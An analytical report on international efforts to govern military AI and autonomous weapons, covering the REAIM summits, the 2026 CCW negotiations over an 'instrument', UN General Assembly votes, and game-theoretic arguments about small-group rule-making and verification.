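CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) summarises political scientists' standard account of how a voluntary norm can spread. A few promoters propose the norm, enough important states accept it that others follow, and eventually governments observe it out of habit. This is easier when states are willing to adopt the norm, others can check compliance, and someone can respond to a breach. The texts on military AI have done fairly well on willingness to adopt, but poorly on checking compliance and responding to breaches.

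Supporters can point to some influence. The Netherlands and South Korea took ideas from the summits to the UN General Assembly, where a large majority backed their resolutions. In early 2025 the Singaporean research institute RSIS argued that REAIM had nudged China and the United States in a good direction, since both had voted for the first resolution. But within a year, after a change of president, the United States changed its vote.

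The texts can also help officials argue for testing within their own ministries. At the opening session in A Coruña, a panel recommended shortening military procurement. A later article in Just Security objected that the slow steps partly serve to check that a system is technically sound, and cited the summit's recommendations on testing. An engineer who wants another month of trials can point to a document that the country's own ministers have endorsed. Such arguments probably work best in countries whose policy is still unsettled, and are unlikely to persuade a minister who has already classified testing as an obstacle.

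Voluntary texts may also make binding law easier to agree on later, as diplomats get used to common terms and lawyers learn which promises armed forces can keep. A later treaty could make the recommended audit trails mandatory. This seems more likely for record-keeping than for limits on a weapon's use, where governments have more to lose.

The main objection is that the most important states are the least bound by these norms. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries, and neither endorsed the latest text. Russia has consistently opposed such efforts. A government can also sign for its reputation and change nothing, which CIGI calls "norm signalling". Since nobody checks compliance, outsiders cannot easily tell such a government from a sincere one.

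The American record gives this objection a good deal of support, but the 45 endorsers are not mere bystanders. They include three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Turkey, a major exporter of drones. Ukraine signed while fighting a war in which it relies heavily on drones and increasingly on AI.

Australia and Britain, the United States' AUKUS partners, are also on the list. If the United States now tests an algorithm less thoroughly than they have said they would, they can repeat the tests, accept the American results or go without the software. Repeating the tests would take time and require access to the model. Accepting the results would be quicker, but how far Britain and Australia kept their promise would then depend on an American decision.

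### What middle powers propose

The most ambitious proposals came from the Global Commission on REAIM, an independent body with a two-year mandate from the Dutch government. It made five main recommendations in its September 2025 report. According to Harjani and Liu, the Pathways text reflects two of them, which concern respect for law and ethics, and human responsibility. The signatories left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. Nuclear-armed states would have obvious reasons to resist the first. The other two would mostly have required money and staff time, so their omission suggests that even willing governments did not want to commit much to the process.

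Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to carry on without waiting for Washington or Beijing. They would keep inviting both governments but worry less about whether either takes part. They also suggest that REAIM take over the training and advice that the American declaration was meant to provide, because armed forces want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. This would suit countries with little expertise of their own, though the summits have so far had limited reach among them. RSIS found that only three South-East Asian states, Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore, had endorsed the Seoul text, and only Singapore had endorsed the American declaration.

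Others have suggested changing how REAIM works. Harjani and Liu think another closing document would add little, and want future summits to focus on implementing the existing ones. Just Security raises the possibility of a year-round dialogue that includes companies and researchers. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) also discusses more work with industry. UN representatives started work in Spain on a catalogue of voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI, according to heise's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

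Ariga proposes using Pax Silica because the United States needs its partners' minerals, machines and factories. Members would agree on minimum standards for testing, documentation and incident reporting, and only systems that met them would qualify for shared computing power or joint projects. Members would also set common rules for tracing and protecting data, since one country's corrupted dataset could spoil a model that several armed forces use. South Korea and the Netherlands, which belong to both Pax Silica and REAIM, would be natural sponsors.

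The proposal has an advantage over another declaration, because a company that wanted the contract would have to do the tests. But it works only if the partners are willing to use their leverage. The Dutch government would have to bargain over ASML's machines with an administration that has repeatedly pressured it over them. Ariga also acknowledges how much allies depend on American technology, and compares military AI to the F-35 fighter, whose foreign operators rely on software updates that the United States controls. Washington could respond to a demand for stricter testing by delaying the updates.

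Willing members could begin less confrontationally by applying the standards to their own purchases. Britain, South Korea and the Netherlands could accept one another's test reports and ask American suppliers for the same information. These suppliers might comply if the combined orders were large enough, regardless of what the Pentagon required.

Spain's summit ended without a host for the next one. Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the Pathways text, may host it. *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* (Ndege, 2026) reported in June on plans to bring the discussion there.

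## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Russia was not invited to the REAIM summits, and the United States and China declined to endorse the latest REAIM text. All three belong to the United Nations (UN), where states discuss military AI on two tracks. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons. They could adopt a binding treaty, but any one of them can block it. The General Assembly in New York can discuss any military use of AI and decides by majority, but its resolutions are not binding.

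### A treaty made of protocols

The CCW's rules on weapons are all in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may refuse the others. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

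Every party would therefore have to allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted, and each government would then decide whether to be bound by it. Russia could allow a protocol without ever joining it, but it still has reasons to object because a treaty also affects governments outside it. Manufacturers in member states may stop supplying them with parts, allies may refuse to use a banned weapon in joint operations, and critics can hold every government to the treaty's standard.

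Supporters of a new protocol cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted before armies had come to rely on such weapons. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Armies gave up little in 1995 because a laser built to blind people has few other uses, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to drones, missiles and guns that armies already own. The parties have not adopted a protocol on any new subject since 2003.

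The parties first held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. Most of its members are diplomats, military officers and government lawyers. Other states and campaign groups may attend, but only the parties make decisions.

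In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations record of the decision. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same text for three years.

The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft from states' proposals and revised it as delegations commented. Diplomats called it the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a warning that no part of it had consensus until all of it did. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was already good enough to start negotiations. By the group's last session a year later, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the draft,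 according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Agreement on the final report was in doubt until the last day. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, Belgium had warned at the March session against a "consensus spree" in which delegates deleted whatever anyone disliked. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that diplomats were saying on Friday 4 September that American and Russian opposition might prevent an agreement. In den Bosch asked delegates to "stop the clock", a custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted the report by consensus.

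Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator. The mention of loss of life apparently came from the long argument over the word "lethal".

In den Bosch explained the paragraph before the group adopted it, in a session the United Nations transcribed. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can find and kill people by itself is therefore covered even if its manufacturer sells it for destroying radars. The definition excludes weapons aimed at a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. A missile that steers itself to a particular column of tanks picked out by an officer is therefore excluded, but a missile sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley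 is covered because it chooses among possible targets.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a specialist in military law, argues that the wording is looser than it seems. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts the weapon needs to work, while the final text covers components "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest drone may attack. The combination can change from one strike to the next. Read literally, the definition might make a sensor or a data-processing centre part of a weapon because it could feed information to one, and states might then have to review its legality before using it. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this and expects the question to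 return in any negotiation.

The 2024 and 2025 drafts took what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning autonomous weapons that can never comply with international humanitarian law (the treaties and customs that govern the conduct of war) and regulating the rest. Under those drafts, states could not use an autonomous weapon that was indiscriminate by nature, that caused unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use lawfully. International humanitarian law already forbids all of this. The final text affirms that this law and its prohibitions apply to autonomous weapons, according to In den Bosch's description at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

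The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, wanted much more. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also wanted states to use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military "by nature". A tank is always military, whereas a farmhouse is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. Software may recognise a tank fairly well, but it is much harder to program a machine to tell who is inside a farmhouse and what they are doing there.

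According to In den Bosch, the final text requires enough "control and human judgment" to comply with the law, and describes how people are to exercise them. It adds measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Other elements cover legal reviews and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

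None of this requires a person to approve each shot. The earlier drafts suggest that control can mean limiting the kinds of target a weapon may attack, how long it operates, over what area and on what scale. A commander who sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars can reasonably judge which civilians might be nearby if the drone may search an empty stretch of coast for twenty minutes. If it may search a whole province for two days, that judgment is mostly a guess, because buses, refugees and ambulances will have moved in the meantime.

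Several paragraphs of the report use "must", which normally signals an obligation. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that it understood these paragraphs only as reminders of duties each state already has. In Turkey's view, the language on control creates no new standard and does not require constant supervision, and a system may act autonomously within limits a person has approved beforehand. Turkey also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

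Austria, which wanted such an instrument, accepted the same report. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the text did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result". It is the most detailed text on autonomous weapons that the United States, Russia and China have all accepted. They could accept it partly because it left open whether any of it would become law.

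### Rival plans for the Review Conference

Only the parties could decide what the experts should do next, and they hold a review conference about every five years. The Seventh Review Conference was due to open in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In August, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

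Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. In October they proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol before the end of 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold, who writes a newsletter on arms diplomacy and favours a treaty, details both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

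Russia had set out its position at the preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate called the CCW the best forum for the subject and wanted the expert group to continue, but as "a forum for discussions". The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, arguing that existing law already applies and that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians. Russia agreed that people should control these weapons, provided that each state decides how.

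The American government preferred voluntary guidelines, which fits its wider policy of speeding up its own military's use of AI. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. China's delegate supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

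Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, the first morning of the talks, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The observers include campaign groups and the Red Cross. Russia had done much the same in November 2024, when the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The parties again met informally, which kept the talks going, but Russia succeeded in excluding observers, including the EU.

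The United States then proposed five more years of talks aimed at voluntary guidelines rather than a treaty, which would have postponed a result until 2031. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws this and other details from reports by NPR and Politico.

From Tuesday to Thursday, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Decisions required consensus, so the supporters could not adopt the plan by majority.

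By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that someone has not accepted. Delegates had also added a sentence saying the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last two days.

| Stage | What the parties would do |
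|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
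| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

On Friday night, delegates dropped the term "framework protocol", which few people seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of going home with nothing. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions that allowed negotiations of any kind. At two in the morning, Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and within an hour and a half both phrases were out of the text. The conference announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday 21 November.

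### What the new mandate allows

The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and will then report to the parties. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument or rule one out. The group can recommend a protocol or a non-binding text, and the parties will then choose.

The word "elaborate" may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But its mandate specified a convention, so delegates knew they were drafting a treaty. The autonomous weapons group has to decide what kind of document it is writing while it works on the contents. Governments usually accept stricter language in a text that will not bind them, so a delegation unsure whether it is drafting a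 guideline or a treaty will probably negotiate as if it were a treaty and resist firm wording.

A single objection can also stop the work at two points, because the group needs consensus on its text and the parties then need consensus to adopt it as a protocol. Russia or the United States could help write a fairly strong text and then refuse to make it binding.

The mandate still improves on the last one in some respects. The experts now have to produce an instrument rather than "elements" of one, they have a deadline, and they can start from the September text. The United States did not get the five years it wanted, or a promise that the result would be voluntary.

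### Russia, the United States and the others

Accounts of the week disagree on who was mainly responsible. Politico, as Stanciuc relays it, emphasized Russia because it blocked formal negotiations all week and kept observers out. Jurist blames opposition from "major military powers", including the United States and Russia. Løvold also blames both countries. He says Russia made the final objections, but thinks the two governments had weakened the text together since September and that both got what they wanted.

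The order of the concessions partly supports each version. Russia's last objections led to the removal of "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". But the parties had already given up the commitment to a binding protocol, in an attempt to satisfy both the Americans and the Russians. If Russia had accepted the two o'clock text, the group would have had a mandate to negotiate something of uncertain legal force. Russia's open resistance also spared the United States from being the last delegation objecting in the middle of the night.

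Other governments were reluctant too. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred the term "international instrument". South Korea and Britain have both endorsed REAIM's voluntary principles, so a government can support responsible use of military AI and still not want a treaty on it. The consensus rule tends to hide this reluctance, because these governments can stay quiet as long as Russia objects.

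### "Significant step forward" or failure?

Switzerland held the conference presidency. Its ambassador, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate.

The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said armed forces were already using autonomous technology on the battlefield and that delay put civilians at risk. Before the conference, the coalition had said that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol because it would waste resources.

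The Swiss are right that no stronger outcome was possible that night, because Russia would not have accepted one. The critics are asking whether states should keep negotiating under a rule that lets one country block a stronger outcome. By the end of 2028, states will have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for nearly fifteen years, and two more years is a long time when armies update the software every few weeks. Some of the disappointed governments may look for a forum without a veto, as the sponsors of the cluster munitions convention did.

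### Votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly has 193 members, none of which has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in October and November, and the full Assembly usually repeats the vote in December. The totals differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the votes. Austria has sponsored the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored those on other military AI.

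| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI (79/239), December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
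| AI in nuclear command, First Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Eight states, including Russia and the United States |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Resolution 79/239 was the Assembly's first on military AI in general. It affirmed that international law applies to AI in the armed forces at every stage from design to use, and asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states, companies and researchers. It imposed no limits, and its main effect was to add the military software that the CCW talks leave out to the UN's agenda.

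The follow-up in 2025, resolution 80/58, called for three days of informal discussions. Russia and the United States voted against it, while China voted in favour. American diplomats argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

The Mexican-led resolution on nuclear command had much less support than the others. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep AI in their command and communication systems under human control, which goes further than the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima. Many of the 44 abstentions came from allies of the United States, which rely on its nuclear weapons for protection and seldom vote for resolutions on how nuclear powers should manage their arsenals. Several nuclear-armed states, whose support the resolution most needed, voted against it.

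On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Review Conference, 163 states voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The text did not say that the instrument had to be binding, though campaigners often treat such a total as support for a treaty. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, yet all four resisted binding rules in Geneva, according to the EU diplomats. Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states is probably a better guide to support for a treaty, though it also includes governments that were merely open to the idea. The General Assembly also has 65 more members than the CCW has parties, so some of the states voting in New York had no say in Geneva.

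These resolutions therefore did not produce the treaty the majority wanted, but they showed how few governments were willing to oppose negotiations openly. A majority in the Assembly can also start its own negotiations instead of recommending talks elsewhere, though states that dislike the resulting treaty could still refuse to sign it.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal discussions on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Governments, researchers and companies discussed largely the same topics as at the REAIM summits, but according to Just Security, the main subject was where governments should hold these discussions in future. The United States did not attend. Kenya announced there that it would host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

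Most states wanted one permanent UN forum. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, to meet repeatedly and make recommendations. Several thought it should have a narrow task, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on the last day. The centre can provide research and training between meetings but cannot negotiate for governments.

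Supporters of a single forum argue that too many meetings cover the subject. A small foreign ministry may have one or two people working on all of disarmament, and they already follow UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. A new working group would help them only if it replaced some existing meetings. It is not obvious which ones it could replace, because the CCW's group will continue until 2028 and the sponsors of the new proposal are also the main supporters of REAIM.

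In June, many governments wanted to know what the Review Conference would do before they committed themselves. The CCW will now keep autonomous weapons on its agenda for another two years, which makes the scope of a new forum easier to define. It should cover all other military AI, including the software suspected of contributing to the strike on the school in Minab.

Russia told the meeting that it did not object to talks, as long as they worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. It suggested holding them in the UN Disarmament Commission, which only makes recommendations. Just Security calls this possibly "mischievous", because the United States had stopped the Commission from meeting formally in 2026 by opposing an agenda item on new technologies. China supported a new UN process and criticised the absent Americans for supervising their AI companies poorly.

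Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade Russia and the United States to take part, because either could block anything it disliked. The Review Conference is a strong argument against using that rule to write limits on weapons. The rule would do less harm in a group working on information exchange or common procedures for reporting accidents, because such measures are of little use unless the major powers take part. Even so, the present American administration has shown no interest in any UN process on military AI, whatever the voting rule.

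### The civil bodies

The UN General Assembly created two newer bodies on AI in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the technology's risks and benefits, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Assembly restricted both to non-military matters, which made them easier to agree on. The United States still voted against the list of panel members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2.

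The panel may study whether a model gives reliable answers under pressure, but it has no mandate to say whether an army should use that model to choose targets. Its findings could still help defence ministries, since armed forces increasingly buy the same models as everyone else.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for a separate World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology more widely, particularly with developing countries. China does not appear to have offered the organisation as a place to negotiate limits on military AI, including its own.

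## Can a few states make rules for the rest?

In November 2026 most of the governments in Geneva wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under the consensus rule, they settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. Five or ten willing states would have agreed more easily, but other countries might have ignored the result. Political scientists have argued for years over whether small groups can make rules that matter beyond their members. Most of that debate concerns climate change and trade, where universal talks stalled earlier.

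### The case for fewer countries

The American political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *The New "New Multilateralism"* (Patrick, 2015). The journalist Moisés Naím popularised it in 2009 in *Minilateralism*, where he told governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He put this "magic number" at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gases, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation.

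For military AI, the number of states needed depends on what the rule covers. A rule on the most capable models would need the United States and China, whose companies build them. A rule on advanced chips would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Dozens of states make or buy armed drones, so a group small enough to agree quickly would leave most of them out.

Falkner (2015) explains in *A minilateral solution for global climate change* why small groups bargain faster. They have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike. If they also meet in private, negotiators have less reason to perform for an audience and more chance to build trust. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then met informally and agreed on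 a short political text.

But Falkner adds that they succeeded because they avoided the hardest question, how to divide the cuts in emissions. Meeting in a smaller group had not changed what any of them wanted. Biden and Xi's promise in Lima about human control of nuclear weapons has a similar weakness, since it didn't define "control".

The need for secrecy is a stronger argument for small groups in defence than in climate policy. The AUKUS partners could hardly share submarine recordings with 128 governments, including some that own the submarines being recorded. Patrick also points out that rivals can cooperate in one small group while they quarrel elsewhere, and that governments can try several designs and copy the ones that work.

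### What the outsiders lose

Naím expected the countries left out to call his approach undemocratic. He answered that any country willing to follow the rules could join later, though latecomers would still have to accept rules that others had written. In 2003 the United States and a few partners started the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which states cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other states could join if they endorsed the founders' principles. Patrick notes that this made the original purpose more likely to survive as the group grew, but a government joining late might object to this condition.

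In a universal forum, weaker states can sometimes get something in return for their consent. Patrick gives the example of the bargain over nuclear weapons, in which the nuclear powers promised other states help with peaceful nuclear energy. A small club of suppliers has less need to offer anything. A country whose people are more likely to be hit by autonomous weapons than to build them can argue its case at the UN but not in AUKUS.

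Small groups can also become rival blocs. In 2015 the Obama administration tried to keep Britain, France, Germany and Italy out of China's new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but all four joined. Patrick took this as a warning that if the United States picks whichever forum suits it, other powers will learn to do the same. The American-led Pax Silica and China's plan for an AI organisation in Shanghai fit that warning. With many forums, a government can also more easily avoid an unwelcome decision by insisting that the subject belongs in a different one.

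Legitimacy is harder to measure. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009) criticized Naím and his early critics for almost entirely ignoring questions of law. A treaty among ten states does not bind an eleventh, even if its terms are sensible. Patrick observes that informal groups of officials may also escape oversight by their own parliaments.

Patrick favours small groups on balance, but found little concrete evidence that they achieve more than formal organisations. The Major Economies Forum brought together 17 large emitters of greenhouse gases, and he called its achievements negligible.

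In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) take a position between the two. A regime complex is a loosely connected set of separate agreements and institutions on one subject, with no overall authority. They expect a single comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful states have similar interests. Where interests differ, they argue, a regime complex can be better than any politically possible comprehensive agreement, because states can accept different commitments and revise them at different speeds.

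This is a useful correction to critics who compare real small groups with an ideal treaty. The forums on military AI already form a regime complex. But Keohane and Victor warn that such a complex can end in chaos, and they want its rules to be compatible and clear enough to follow. The present arrangements do poorly on clarity, as the vague Shenzhen promise shows. On climate change, their own example, Keohane and Victor saw little reason in the published version (2011) to expect emissions cuts fast enough to meet widely discussed goals.

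### Counting the vetoes

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter under a consensus rule. Suppose each party has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each party:

| Parties | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 25 | 78% |
| 128, as in the CCW | 28% |

Although every party is almost certain to agree, the 128-party forum fails to reach agreement nearly three times in four. For it to have the same 98 percent chance of agreement as a two-party forum, each party would need to be about 99.98 percent likely to accept.

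Governments watch one another, and allies often vote together, so the assumption that they decide independently is too simple. If all 128 followed the same lead, the chance of agreement would be 99 percent, and adding more governments would not lower it. A reluctant government may also stay quiet and let another government raise the objection, as some did when Russia objected in Geneva.

Some parties are also more likely to object than others. Suppose 127 of them each have a 99.9 percent chance of accepting, and one has a 10 percent chance. The chance that all 128 accept is about 9 percent. If the reluctant state leaves, the chance rises to 88 percent. If it stays and 126 of the others leave, the chance is still only 10 percent. A smaller forum therefore helps mainly when it excludes the states that would object, and for weapons these may be the states whose restraint matters most.

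The calculation also treats the text as fixed, whereas diplomats can weaken it until nobody objects, as they did in November.

### The Dutch minister's dilemma

Even if every government agrees to a rule, each has to decide whether to keep it. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described at the REAIM summit in Spain.

In the standard version of the game, two players each choose between restraint and cheating. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the player.

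| | Rival shows restraint | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You show restraint** | 3 each | You get 0, rival gets 4 |
| **You cheat** | You get 4, rival gets 0 | 1 each |

If they play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Repeated play can change this, because a player who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, the value a player gives the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth nine-tenths of a point now. Suppose each player shows restraint until the other cheats, then cheats in every round after that.

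- Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
- Cheating brings 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or δ ≥ 1/3, so even fairly impatient governments could keep such an agreement.

Suppose cheating goes unseen for five rounds. The cheater collects 4 in each of them before the other side responds. The condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.80. If discovery took ten rounds, δ would have to be at least about 0.90.

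The discount factor also covers the risk that the agreement will end for some other reason. If a round is a year, and a government sees a one-in-four chance each year that an election or a trade war will end the deal, its discount factor cannot be above 0.75. That is high enough if the government would discover cheating within a year, but not if discovery would take five years. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that leaders who concentrate power in their own hands make their countries' promises less credible. Faster verification can make up for some of that lost credibility.

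Imperfect verification can be enough. If inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheater after every round, a one-in-eight chance makes restraint worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.8. This favours the patchy methods that are already possible, such as visits to data centres and protection for whistleblowers. But the calculation leaves out false alarms, which could lead a government to abandon an agreement and punish a rival that had complied. It also assumes that punishment still works when it comes. If a few years of secret cheating gave one side a decisive military lead, the other side's response would be too late.

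One of the better arguments for small groups is that their members can watch one another and respond to a breach. Keohane and Victor cite the North Pacific fur seal treaty, whose few members could do both. If one party to a 128-member agreement cheats, the others cannot easily drop their own restraint without also harming those that complied. Keohane and Victor recommend small steps, so that each state's next concession depends on what its partners did after the last one.

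Some AI problems are easier than this. Kahler describes the risks of AI as a "dilemma of common aversion", in which both sides want to avoid the same outcome and mostly need to coordinate. He thinks loose arrangements may be enough. That reasoning fits a warning line between Washington and Beijing, because neither gains much if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. It does not fit a limit on useful weapons, because each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

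### Did earlier clubs change anyone else's behaviour?

Small groups have made rules on weapons and technology before, though they began with very different members.

| Agreement | Who began it | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | United States and West European allies | Most of NATO, Japan and later Australia | The Soviet bloc and China, its targets; neutral states such as Sweden |
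| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | The G7 | 35 members, including Russia and India | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Pledge on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | United States and China | The rest of the G20 | Most states outside the G20, including Iran and North Korea |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Canada, with Austria, Norway and others | More than 160 states | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
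| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Norway and a few partners | 111 states | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |

Through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the Western allies tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes the arrangement as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". CoCom tried to get every major supplier to apply the same rules, but did not try to persuade Moscow to accept them.

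In the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions each year. By the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had about a thousand officers working to steal foreign technology. In the most notorious breach, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling equipment, which a shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused until it learned that French firms were already selling similar machines. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987, several years after the sale. The case involved both problems in the game, cheating in response to others' cheating and late discovery.

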